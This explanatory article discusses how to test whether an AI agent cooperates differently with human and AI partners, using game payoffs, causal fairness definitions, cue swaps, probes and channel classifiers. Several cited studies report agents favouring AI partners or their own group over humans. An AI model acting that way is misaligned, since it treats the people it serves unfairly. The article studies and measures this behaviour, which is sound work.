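# Testing whether an AI agent's cooperation depends on whether its partner is human or AI

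## What it means for cooperation to depend on partner type

An AI agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions, and many agents now deal with both people and other AI agents. Partner-type conditioning is a difference in an agent's behaviour caused by whether it infers, or is told, that its partner is human or AI. The conditioning is latent if it exists in the agent's internal state or habits of action but does not appear in its instructions, its partners' labels or its own explanations. For example, an agent might share computing time more readily with other AI agents than with people, even though a developer could find no reason for this in any instruction it had received.

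### A cooperation problem and an agent that faces it

In a cooperation problem, two parties gain if both cooperate, but a party that cooperates alone loses out. The table shows the rewards for an agent that can either share a resource or keep it. A reward is the score that training pushes an agent to increase. The partner has the same choice and, with the roles reversed, the same rewards.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
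|---|---|---|
| **Agent shares** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps** | 1 | 1 |

These payoffs define a Stag Hunt, a standard game in the study of cooperation. The numbers come from *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021). If the partner shares with probability q, sharing earns the agent 3q on average and keeping always earns 1, so sharing is better when q is above one third. An agent that must choose before it sees the partner's move can use any information that helps it estimate q.

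An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it has observed, usually by giving each action a probability. A neural network computes this rule through activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with memory as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where the internal state h, a set of activations, depends at step t on the previous state and the new observation o. The agent picks its action from hₜ alone, so whatever it knows about its partner can affect the action only if hₜ contains that information.

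Partner type, written T, is a hidden variable. It has a definite value in every episode, but the agent sees only cues, which are observable features that carry information about T, such as wording, reply times or the pattern of play. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked language models which family of models had written a given answer. GPT models were recognizable mainly by their style and reasoning, while expressed preferences helped more in identifying Claude models. That task was to tell one AI from another, which may be harder or easier than telling an AI from a person.

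### The causal diagram

Two arrows leave partner type. One goes to the cues and the other to the partner's behaviour, since people and AI systems may play differently. Both lead into the agent's internal state, and from there to its action:

- partner type → cues → internal state → action
- partner type → partner's behaviour → internal state → action

The partner's behaviour is a mediator: partner type affects it, and it in turn affects what the agent does. It also has a second role. The partner's past moves feed the agent's internal state, while the partner's next move, which the agent cannot see yet, combines with the agent's action to fix the reward. No arrow runs from partner type straight to the reward, and that missing arrow is all it means for a reward to ignore identity. (If someone tells the agent what its partner is, the label adds one more arrow into the internal state. In a long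 episode the agent's action also influences the partner's later moves, so the diagram needs a fresh copy for each round.)

### Why a reward that ignores identity is not enough

If human and AI partners share at different rates, an agent that can guess its partner's type can guess q more accurately. A better guess at q can increase the agent's reward, even though the reward has no term for type. However, some differences in rates give the agent no extra reward.

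In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a harsher game than the Stag Hunt, against either OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another person. When people faced the AI and could not chat with it, they opened with cooperation 50–65% of the time, and the AI did so 98–100% of the time. Both rates are well above one third, so with the payoffs in the table an agent should share with everyone, and knowing the partner's type would not raise its payoff.

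Suppose keeping earns 2.25 points instead of 1. The threshold for sharing rises to 75%, which lies between the two rates. If half the partners are humans who share 60% of the time and half are AI systems who share 98% of the time, an agent that always shares averages 2.37 points, while an agent that shares only with the AI partners averages about 2.60. Training that rewards only points will tend to favour the second agent. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from a different game in which the people knew they faced an AI and GPT-5.2 was playing people, not another agent. In the same experiment, when the two sides could chat before every round, people opened cooperatively 85–93% of the time. Those rates would put both types of partner above the threshold and remove the second agent's advantage.

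*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a general condition using causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for a decision and for the reward. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race influences which school a student attends and the school influences the grade, while gender has no effect on the grade. Race therefore has a response incentive, through the school, even though the predictor never receives race as an input, while gender, which the predictor does receive, has none.

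A partner's writing style has the same role as the school, except that it need not affect anything, whereas a school affects grades. The style is informative because partner type influences both the style and the partner's next move. The agent's incentive to use the style also depends on what else it can see. If a long record of the partner's play already reveals everything the style could about the next move, an optimal agent can ignore the style, though partner type may still influence the agent's action through the record.

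Everitt and colleagues also prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. For a cooperating agent, counterfactual fairness requires that the distribution of its actions would be the same had the partner been of the other type. The proof covers only a single decision and optimal policies, and it gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

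Trained agents are rarely optimal, and the best evidence of how they behave comes from a boat race built by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues. Six players pair off to row across a river towards apples, and a boat moves well only if both rowers paddle. Every player is purple or teal. Each learner trained with 20 bots, always with ten cooperators and ten defectors, and ten bots of each colour. The experimenters varied only how closely colour was correlated with cooperation. The reward depended on apples and rowing, not colour. The experimenters then tested each learner in 50 episodes with new bots, whose colour did not predict whether they would cooperate.

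Learners from strongly biased communities kept choosing partners by colour. Their reliance on colour was roughly proportional to the bias they had trained under. The experimenters had not expected this proportionality, because their theory implied that a reward-maximiser would fully exploit any detectable bias. Learners with memory relied on colour less in the last race than in the first, but none reliably ignored it. The result shows that a dependence on partner type can persist after the correlation that made it useful has gone. It does not transfer directly to an agent that has to work out its partner's type from a few messages, because these were small networks choosing whom to row with, and they could see each partner's colour.

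Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a partner by a visible trait that has correlated with the trait that matters. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, a preference for one group as such. Language models may already have something closer to a taste, regardless of the reward. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents allocated more points to their own group in all-agent settings, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports more conformity when the majority consists of other AI systems.

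### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An agent controls a scarce resource, such as a block of computing time. In each episode, a partner sends it a few messages asking for some of the resource, and the agent decides once whether to share or keep it. The agent's reward is set by a payoff table and does not depend on who the partner is. The agent has trained with both human and AI partners, and its developers do not know whether it learned to treat them differently.

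To find out, the developers prepare 400 matched pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair have the same resource, request, reply times and record of the partner's past moves. Only the wording of the messages differs, reading as a person's in one episode and as an AI's in the other. Neither episode labels the partner as human or AI. The developers will compute the cooperation gap, which is the agent's sharing rate with AI partners minus its sharing rate with human partners, so a positive gap means the agent favours AI partners. Because the record of play is identical within each pair, the partner's behaviour can't explain a gap, and one larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

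This comparison is a cue swap. Any swap changes the partner's type, or the signs of it, keeps everything else in the episode the same, and compares the agent's actions across the two versions. A label swap changes only what the agent is told about its partner. A cue swap changes the features from which the agent could infer the partner's type. A full partner swap actually replaces a human partner with an AI, or the reverse.

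The other main instrument is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a chosen property, here partner type, from a weighted sum of the agent's activations. Researchers fit the weights on episodes where they know the partner type, without changing the agent, and then score the probe on episodes they didn't use for fitting.

### Four questions

"Does the agent treat humans and AIs differently?" runs together four questions, and they need different tests.

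| Question | What the answer describes | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can type be inferred from what the agent sees? | The observations | Judges or a separate classifier, given the same inputs as the agent |
| Is type represented inside the agent? | The activations | A linear probe, with checks on what its accuracy means |
| Does type change what the agent does? | The policy | A swap, plus an intervention on the activations to find out how |
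| Is the change objectionable? | The policy, against a standard | A decision about which routes in the diagram are acceptable |

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. An agent may encode little about its partner's type even when the messages make it obvious, perhaps because it never had a use for that information. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents came to encode their partners' skill from task reward alone, but encoded much less of it when they had no influence over what the partner did. A yes to a later question does, however, require a yes to the earlier ones. If the wording in the 400 pairs does not reveal the type to anyone, a cooperation gap of zero is not evidence of how the agent behaves when the cues are clear.

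The gap between the second question and the third causes the most trouble. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts the relation in logical terms: a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its internal representations, but extractability does not show that the model uses it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the same point as a formal proposition. With partner type as the property, a probe may read T from the activations perfectly well while

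P(action | do(T = human)) = P(action | do(T = AI)),

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the type from outside and does not merely observe it. A full partner swap estimates the two sides of that equation. A cue swap estimates the part of any difference that travels through the cues.

Language models often fail to use information they have, or use it badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from models' activations. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by acting optimally on what the probes decoded. The models' statements about the hidden facts were also less accurate than the probes in four of five comparisons, so asking an agent whether it thinks its partner is human is a poor substitute for any of the tests.

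A failed probe is also inconclusive. Researchers favour linear probes partly because a simple decoder can approximate what the next layer of a network could read, as *Use and usability* (2026) explains. But a network may store partner type in a form that no linear probe can recover and still act on it.

A swap can show a gap even if the agent never estimated what its partner was. Suppose the human-sounding messages in the invented example are a little vaguer than the AI-sounding ones, and the agent shares less with anyone who makes a vague request. The resulting gap would still be a difference in how people fare, but it would not be partner-type conditioning, and it would need a different remedy. The third question therefore needs an intervention as well as a swap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information that a probe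 has found and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. If erasing the information about partner type closes the gap, and erasing something unrelated does not, the inferred type becomes a much better explanation than vagueness.

A gap is not necessarily a fault. If humans in an agent's environment keep everything more often than AIs do, an agent that shares less with partners who have kept everything in the past will share less with humans, and many people would call that reasonable. The record of play is the same within each of the 400 pairs, so the agent's developers cannot use that defence for a gap found there. They might offer another, such as that human-sounding messages predict a worse next move. Whether that excuses the gap depends on which routes from partner type to action one accepts.

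## Deciding which dependence counts as unfair

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a standard of the same name for algorithms that make predictions about people, such as how well an applicant will do at law school. Their definition can be applied to a cooperating agent with almost no changes. Applied in full, though, it rules out some behaviour that most people would call fair, so developers also have to decide through which routes a partner's type may affect the agent's actions.

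### The definition

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a).

| Symbol | In the original | For a cooperating agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protected attribute, such as race | Partner type, T |
| a and a′ | The actual value and an alternative | Human and AI, or the reverse |
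| Ŷ | The prediction | The agent's action |
| X | The person's other observed features | The interaction history: the partner's messages, reply times and moves |
| U | Background variables that no observed variable causes | Everything that partner type does not cause, such as the chance events behind each move |

Writing D for the agent's action, the condition for an episode with a human partner becomes

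P(D[T←human](U) = share | X = x, T = human) = P(D[T←AI](U) = share | X = x, T = human).

Everything to the right of the bar describes what actually happened, and it is the same on both sides. The left side is the chance that the agent shares in the actual episode. The right side is the chance that it would have shared in that same episode if its partner had been an AI. On the right side, the history x serves only as evidence about the background variables, so anything that partner type affects, including the partner's moves, may differ from what x records.

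A weaker condition would require only that the agent's average chance of sharing be the same whichever partner type an experimenter sets. Kusner and colleagues reject this condition because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose the agent in the invented example always makes the same choice when it sees the same input. In 60 of the 400 pairs it shares only with the AI-sounding partner, and in another 60 it shares only with the human-sounding one. The cooperation gap is then zero, even though the wording changed the agent's choice in 120 pairs.

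### Computing the counterfactual

Nobody can observe how an episode would have gone with the other type of partner, so we have to infer it from a causal model, which lists the variables and the equations that show how each depends on its causes. Kusner and colleagues use a three-step method from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models.

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose also that AI partners cooperate in 90% of rounds and human partners in 70% (both numbers are invented), whatever the agent does. A simple model gives each round a random number u between 0 and 1. A human partner cooperates if u is below 0.7, and an AI partner cooperates if u is below 0.9. In this episode, the partner was human and defected in the last round.

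1. **Infer the background variables.** A human defects only when u is at least 0.7, so u lies between 0.7 and 1.
2. **Set the type.** Replace the human's rule with the AI's and leave u alone.
3. **Recompute.** An AI partner would have cooperated if u was below 0.9, which covers two-thirds of the range from 0.7 to 1. The agent copies its partner, so it would have shared with probability two-thirds.

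In the actual episode the agent was certain to keep the resource, so the two sides of the equation are 0 and 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though partner type does not appear in its rule.

### Why the full definition is too strict

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair, by their definition, if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, meaning variables that the attribute does not affect, either directly or through other variables. Changing the attribute does not change these variables, so it does not change any prediction computed from them.

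For a cooperating agent, the non-descendants include the payoff table and the amount of the resource, but not the partner's moves, because partner type affects how the partner plays. An agent built on the lemma would have to treat a partner who had cooperated twenty times the same as one who had never cooperated. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a predictor can satisfy the definition by flipping a coin, though it will predict badly. An agent that decided by coin flip would be fair in the same sense, but it would share half the time with a partner who always keeps. In the Stag Hunt, it would earn 0 each time it shared with that partner, when keeping would have earned 1.

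The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may use descendants of partner type if the effects of type cancel out. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, people of one race prefer red cars, and so do aggressive drivers, but only aggression causes accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can subtract the group's preference for red and charge only for aggression.

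The same can happen with partner type. Suppose people write shorter requests than AI systems do, and trivial requests also tend to be short. An agent that treats short requests as trivial will share less with people. If it could tell who was human, it could allow for their shorter style. Hiding partner type can therefore lead an agent to share less with people than with AI systems, and an agent that recognises humans may treat them more fairly than one that doesn't.

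### Permitting some routes

Under a path-specific version of the definition, the attribute may affect the decision through some routes but not others. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower acceptance rate than men but also tended to apply for more competitive courses. They argue that if applicants controlled their choice of course, rejections that resulted from that choice are acceptable, and only an effect of gender that bypasses it is discrimination.

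To apply this to an agent, let M be the partner's record of moves and treat it as a permitted mediator. The condition then holds M at its actual value m on both sides:

P(D[T←human, M←m](U) = d | X = x, T = human) = P(D[T←AI, M←m](U) = d | X = x, T = human).

Tit-for-tat meets this condition because it responds to the same last move in the same way, whether its partner is human or AI. The 400 pairs approximate this comparison because both episodes in a pair have the same record and differ only in wording.

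The table applies the three standards to four agents whose partners cooperate at made-up rates of 90% and 70%. The sharing rates exclude the first round.

| Agent | Shares with AI / human partners | Equal rates | Full counterfactual fairness | Path-specific, moves permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% / 70% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgives two-thirds of human defections | 90% / 90% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
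| Shares at random in 80% of rounds | 80% / 80% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tit-for-tat with AI partners, always keeps with humans | 90% / 0% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second agent reaches equal rates only by treating the same defection differently depending on whether a human or an AI committed it. Among the agents that respond to their partner's moves, only plain tit-for-tat meets the path-specific standard.

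Tit-for-tat's gap is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups shrinks, disappears or reverses within every subgroup. Its cooperation rates with humans and AIs differ by 20 percentage points overall but are equal when the partner's last move is the same. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that full counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates in the Berkeley case, if no hidden variable influences both gender and the other variables. Under the full definition, Berkeley's gap would therefore be unfair even if every department had treated men and women alike.

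### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to equal rates?

Equal rates across groups are usually called demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal definition, counterfactual fairness, adds little to it. In one of their two theorems, they start from a counterfactually fair predictor and average the definition over all the observed features. The two groups' rates are then equal if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute.

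The other theorem goes in the opposite direction, starting from any predictor with equal rates. Its construction treats the predictor's output as a background variable and defines a new predictor that reports this variable. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so it is independent of the attribute, and changing the attribute in the new model does not change the output.

Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, accepts the first theorem for the simplest causal diagrams but rejects the second, because calling an output a background variable does not stop the attribute from affecting it. In his counterexample, each person has an actual score and a score they would have had in the other group, with correlation ρ between the two. Grading everyone relative to their own group's average and spread gives both groups the same distribution of grades. But someone who scored two standard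 deviations above their own group's average would, on average, have scored only 2ρ standard deviations above the other group's. Since we can observe only one of each person's scores, no data can determine ρ.

The forgiving agent in the table is a clearer counterexample. It shares at the same rate with human and AI partners, but it always keeps when an AI partner defects. If that partner had been human, the agent would have shared with probability at least two-thirds, whatever the human had done. No choice of causal equations removes this difference.

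Part of the disagreement is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a given model, but their own claim assumes an analyst who may build any model. Developers who know how they assigned partners and what the agent saw cannot choose the model freely, so Silva's position is the right one for them. They can still use the first theorem as a simple check, because if they assign partner types at random and the agent's cooperation rates differ by more than chance, the agent fails full counterfactual fairness. The check does not show which causal route is responsible.

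### How people and AI systems play

Differences like the one between the invented rates of 90% and 70% do occur. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by Anwar and Georgalos, people and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when they played each other. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of the repeated games, and the human defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns. With chat before every round, the figures were 32% and 95%. GPT-5.2 was also less forgiving. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, while people punished in 32–72% of cases, for an average of 0.5–1.5 rounds, depending on the treatment. An agent that responded only to its partner's moves would therefore treat these two kinds of partner differently.

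People also chose different strategies against different partners. The table shows estimates from two groups that could chat before every round. Grim trigger means cooperating until the partner defects, then never cooperating again.

| Strategy | Against a human | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 40% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 15% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 28% | 12% |

The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), while the rise in unconditional cooperation is borderline (p = 0.062). People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI, but by the last three games that difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

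The strategy shares are rough because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all prescribe the same moves until someone defects. Only the rounds after a defection can distinguish them, and those made up about 16% of rounds against the AI and 28% against humans. The experimenters also ran the two groups at different universities.

The finding supports the claim that whether a partner is human or AI affects how that partner plays. It also suggests that human partners adjust their play to what they believe the agent is, so a human's record with an AI agent partly reflects how people treat AI systems.

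### Which mediators to permit

The definition does not settle which mediators to permit. Kusner and colleagues take the choice of protected attribute as given, and Silva calls it a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. Theories of justice offer some guidance. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a family of views that start from equal treatment and allow departures that result from people's responsible choices. One version, luck egalitarianism, adds that differences due to brute luck should be limited.

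**Past moves** are the easiest mediator to defend. A person who keeps the resource round after round has chosen to do so, and an agent that stops sharing is responding to that choice. It is less clear that an AI partner is responsible for its choices, but responding to its moves is still practical, because an agent that shares regardless gives its partner little reason to cooperate.

**Reply times** are harder to justify, because they often reflect luck. A person may be typing on a phone, or an AI system's server may be busy. Anwar and Georgalos gave participants 40 seconds before each round to chat with another human, but 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2, to allow for delays on the AI's side. An agent that counted slow replies as a lack of goodwill would penalise whichever side had the worse connection.

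**Wording as a predictor of the next move** is the developers' remaining defence in the invented example. It means judging a partner by what similar partners did, even when the partner's own record is good. Silva discusses a bank that expects a business to fail because customers are prejudiced against its owner. He argues that the risk is real but the owner is not bound to fail, and that society could share the cost of failure instead of leaving it with the applicant. If the resource is a block of computing time, the developers can probably tolerate losing some of it to partners who don't reciprocate. That would be a reason to forbid using wording this way here, though the reason would be weaker where one wrong guess could do serious damage.

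**Needs** raise the opposite problem because they may justify a gap in favour of humans. Someone who asks for computing time to finish an urgent medical calculation may have a stronger claim than an AI system running a routine test. Under full counterfactual fairness, an agent may not respond to that difference if partner type causes it. A path-specific standard can permit this response by treating need as an allowed mediator. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, mention a comparable practice in medicine, where researchers use attributes such as gender when studying prostate cancer screening. Under the path-specific standard, a gap in favour of humans can be acceptable when an equally large gap in favour of AI partners is not, unless AI partners turn out to have needs of their own.

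An AI partner may still be making its request on behalf of a person, so a partner's type is not a reliable sign of need. If the agent favours whoever sounds human, it will turn away the patient whose hospital uses an AI assistant to book computing time. It is safer to let the agent respond to the need stated in the request, and to let it treat sounding human as evidence of need only where the developers can say which unstated need they have in mind. The request is the same within each of the 400 pairs, so a stated need cannot explain why the agent cooperates more with one type of partner than the other.

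Even a permitted mediator, such as the partner's record of past moves, can carry the effects of earlier unfairness. An agent might refuse to share with humans in the first round and then play tit-for-tat, but play tit-for-tat from the start with AI partners. Its human partner might play grim trigger, which accounted for an estimated 40% of human strategies against GPT-5.2 when there was no chat. That human would cooperate once, see the refusal and never cooperate again. Over ten rounds, the agent would share once with this human and ten times with an AI partner that always cooperates. From the second round on, the agent responds to the same last move in the same way for humans and AIs, so a test that held the record fixed and looked only at later rounds would miss the unfairness. The developers would have to test the first move as well, or permit only the part of the record that the agent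 could not have affected. This problem does not arise in the invented example, where the agent decides only once.

Developers should write these decisions down before they see results, because almost any gap looks excusable once someone finds a mediator that explains it.

### When the reward favours dependence

A standard may also conflict with the agent's reward. As Everitt and colleagues proved, no optimal policy is counterfactually fair if partner type has a response incentive. They also give a way to find out from the causal diagram whether such an incentive is possible:

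1. List what the agent observes before it decides.
2. For each observation, ask whether it could tell the agent anything about the reward, given its other observations and its own decision. If it could not, delete the arrow from that observation to the decision.
3. Look for a path of arrows from the sensitive attribute to the decision. If one remains, the diagram allows a response incentive, and whether there really is one depends on the numbers. If no path remains, a response incentive is impossible.

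In their example of a university that predicts grades, taking the applicant's high school out of the inputs removes the only path from race to the prediction.

Suppose a partner's type influences its next move. The wording of its messages and the record of play can then both help a cooperating agent predict that move, so both arrows stay. Rewriting every message in one uniform style would remove the path through wording but not the path through the record, and an agent that could not see the record could not reciprocate. If both types of partner instead just copy the agent's last move, the agent already knows what its partner will do next. The other observations then don't help predict it, and no path is left.

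Where there is a response incentive, a fair agent earns less reward than an optimal one. In the earlier illustration in which keeping earned 2.25 points, the best agent that treated both types alike gave up a little over 0.2 points per episode. Its developers would have to accept that loss, change the reward or restrict what the agent sees. Where there is no response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

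The theorem relies on the full definition, so it also counts profitable reciprocity as unfair. A response incentive on partner type is a reason to examine the routes, but it does not by itself show that anything is wrong. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), proposes looking at incentives instead of labelling each path fair or unfair. It compares two universities that both see which department an applicant chose. One has no incentive to use information about gender, while the other may have one, which explains why using department choice can be fair at one university and unfair at the other.

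A rule that simply lets an agent respond to "the partner's moves" can also let it treat humans and AIs differently because of what they are. Quick forgiveness is a sign of goodwill, but it is also a sign that the partner is human, since people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment were quicker to forgive than GPT-5.2. One agent might respond to forgiveness by sharing more, while another might infer from it that its partner is human and share less. In both cases the partner's type affects its moves, which then affect the agent's action, so the rule allows both. The developers should let the agent use moves as evidence of how its partner behaves, but not as a cue to whether the partner is human or AI. Telling those two uses apart requires an intervention on the agent's internal state.

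*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* says that its approach requires knowing the decision maker's objective, and compares this difficulty to labelling paths correctly. Developers know the reward they used in training, but they may not know what their agent learned to pursue.

### Whether partner type can change on its own

Kasirzadeh and Smart object to imagining a change in someone's social category. Asking whether an applicant would have been admitted had she been of another race means imagining the same person with a different race and everything else equal. They argue that this may require an incoherent theory of what race is, since race is tied to so much else in a person's life. Their reading is stricter than the original definition, which holds fixed only what the attribute does not affect, but it is still hard to say what the imagined change consists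 of.

Kusner and colleagues reply that changing race is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. A cue swap similarly changes whether the agent perceives its partner as human or AI.

For partner type, unlike race, one can also reply that the counterfactual can be about the episode instead of the partner. Nobody needs to imagine a human version of GPT-5.2, which does not exist, because a developer can give the partner's role in the episode to either a person or an AI system.

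The developers still have to choose which person and which AI system to compare, and the size of a gap will depend on that choice. Human partners include patient adults and hurried teenagers, and AI partners include talkative chatbots and terse scripts. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend making such choices explicit. For the 400 pairs, the developers would have to state whose writing the human-sounding messages imitate and which AI systems the others are modelled on.

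### A causal model that no experiment can confirm

The calculation for tit-for-tat assumed that a single random number u determines what either type of partner would do in a round. If the human and the AI instead have independent random numbers, human partners still cooperate in 70% of rounds and AI partners in 90%, so every experiment gives the same results as before. But a human's defection now gives no information about what an AI would have done, and the chance that the agent would have shared with an AI partner rises from two-thirds to 90%. Other models that fit the same rates give chances anywhere from two-thirds to 1.

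Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, so they recommend treating a causal model as provisional. In this example, the uncertainty affects the size of the violation but not whether there is one, because tit-for-tat fails the full definition under every model in the range.

The path-specific standard needs fewer assumptions. If developers keep the partner's actual moves fixed, they don't have to guess what moves the other type of partner would have made. They can also run the agent on both versions of an episode, which nobody can do with a person. They still have to assume that their edit changed the cues and nothing else that matters.

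Random assignment helps when developers do not know the full causal diagram. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied cases where it is uncertain which variables the sensitive attribute affects. They found that a designer can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole diagram were known, provided that nothing in the diagram influences the attribute, there are no hidden common causes, and the data are not a skewed selection of cases. Developers meet the first condition if they decide by coin toss whether each episode gets a human or an AI partner. Logs from a deployed agent usually do not meet it, because the task may influence whether the partner is a person or an AI system.

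## Checking whether the agent can tell human from AI partners

Before testing whether an agent treats human and AI partners differently, developers should check whether it could tell them apart. If nothing the agent observes distinguishes them, it cannot infer which kind of partner it has, and any gap in cooperation comes from chance or a mistake in the test. If a trivial cue such as message length distinguishes them, every later test may measure the agent's response to that cue. For example, a probe could score well just by detecting message length.

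Developers first measure how well simple classifiers can use what the agent observes to predict whether its partner is human or AI. They then ask the agent itself to guess.

### Missing information and unused information

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) explains why both parts are necessary. A judge may fail to tell human from AI text because the text contains no information about its source, or because the judge doesn't use the information that is there. In the second case, a different judge could succeed.

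Researchers collected answers to Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short tale about deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking. They kept only correct answers, paired each AI answer with a human one, and measured 12 features of the text, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer in each pair came from the AI, based on a weighted sum of the differences in these features. The predictions were 98.3% accurate for GPT-4 and 92.5% accurate for GPT-5.

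More than 3,800 people then judged the same pairs, as did GPT-4 (in November 2024) and GPT-5 (in September 2025). The table shows their sensitivity, which is zero when a judge performs at chance and negative when a judge is usually wrong.

| AI that wrote the answers | Judge | Asked to find the AI answer | Asked to find the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
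| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 relied heavily on length, tending to pick the longer answer whether the question asked for the AI's or the human's. Because GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, this worked when the question asked for the AI's answer and failed when it asked for the human's. GPT-5 correctly treated dense punctuation and redundancy as signs of AI, and typos as signs of a human. People judging GPT-5's answers still gave weight to length, although length no longer distinguished them from human answers.

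Human readers are a poor check on whether messages reveal that their sender is human or AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports that participants in live team chats labelled 31.7% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of their human teammates. The participants could barely tell the difference, but a classifier given the same chats might have done better.

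### Testing each channel

A channel is one kind of observation, such as wording or response time, that can carry cues about whether a partner is human or AI. Several channels can reveal this at once. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 language-model agents took part in group chats. People averaged 5.3 words per message, and the AI agents averaged more than three times that. Each AI agent sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person, on average. People made about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents.

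An AI told to imitate a person may still differ from one in message length and timing. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a chat game in which middle-school students tried to vote out AI doubles that copied their names, interests and writing styles. The students' messages averaged about 9 characters and the doubles' about 33. Timing also exposed some doubles. One student noticed a double repeating a denial faster than anyone could type.

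To test the channels, developers can proceed as follows:

1. **List the channels.** Include labels and metadata, such as account names, even if nobody meant the agent to see them.
2. **Split the data by pair.** Keep both episodes of a pair on the same side of the split. Set aside some human writers and AI models entirely, so that a classifier cannot succeed just by recognising one person's habits.
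3. **Fit a simple classifier to each channel**, then a stronger one to the full text.
4. **Score one episode at a time** on data that the classifier has not seen.
5. **Compare the score with chance.** Within each pair, randomly swap which episode counts as human, refit the classifier, and repeat this many times. The real score should beat nearly all the shuffled ones.

The stronger classifier matters because a weak one can miss a great deal. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, assembled 557 pairs of chats, each with one human–human and one human–AI conversation. A classifier based on word frequencies picked out the human–human chat 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on the same task, reached 78%. (DistilBERT also received the questioner's messages, so the extra input may explain part of the improvement.)

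Scoring one episode at a time matters because comparing episodes makes the task easier. In the same benchmark, GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, correctly classified 77% of individual conversations but 89% of pairs. An agent deciding whether to share usually meets one partner at a time, so the 77% figure is the relevant one.

In the invented example, the developers might get these results:

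| Channel | What the classifier receives | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and metadata | Account names and other fields | 50% |
| Response time | Seconds before each reply | 50% |
| Moves | The partner's past choices | 50% |
| Error patterns | Typos and missing punctuation | 66% |
| Length | Words per message | 84% |
| Wording | The full text | 91% |

The first three scores should be exactly 50%. For instance, both episodes in a pair have the same response times, so a classifier that sees only those times must give both the same answer, and it will be right about one of them. Any other score would mean the two episodes differ in a way the developers did not intend.

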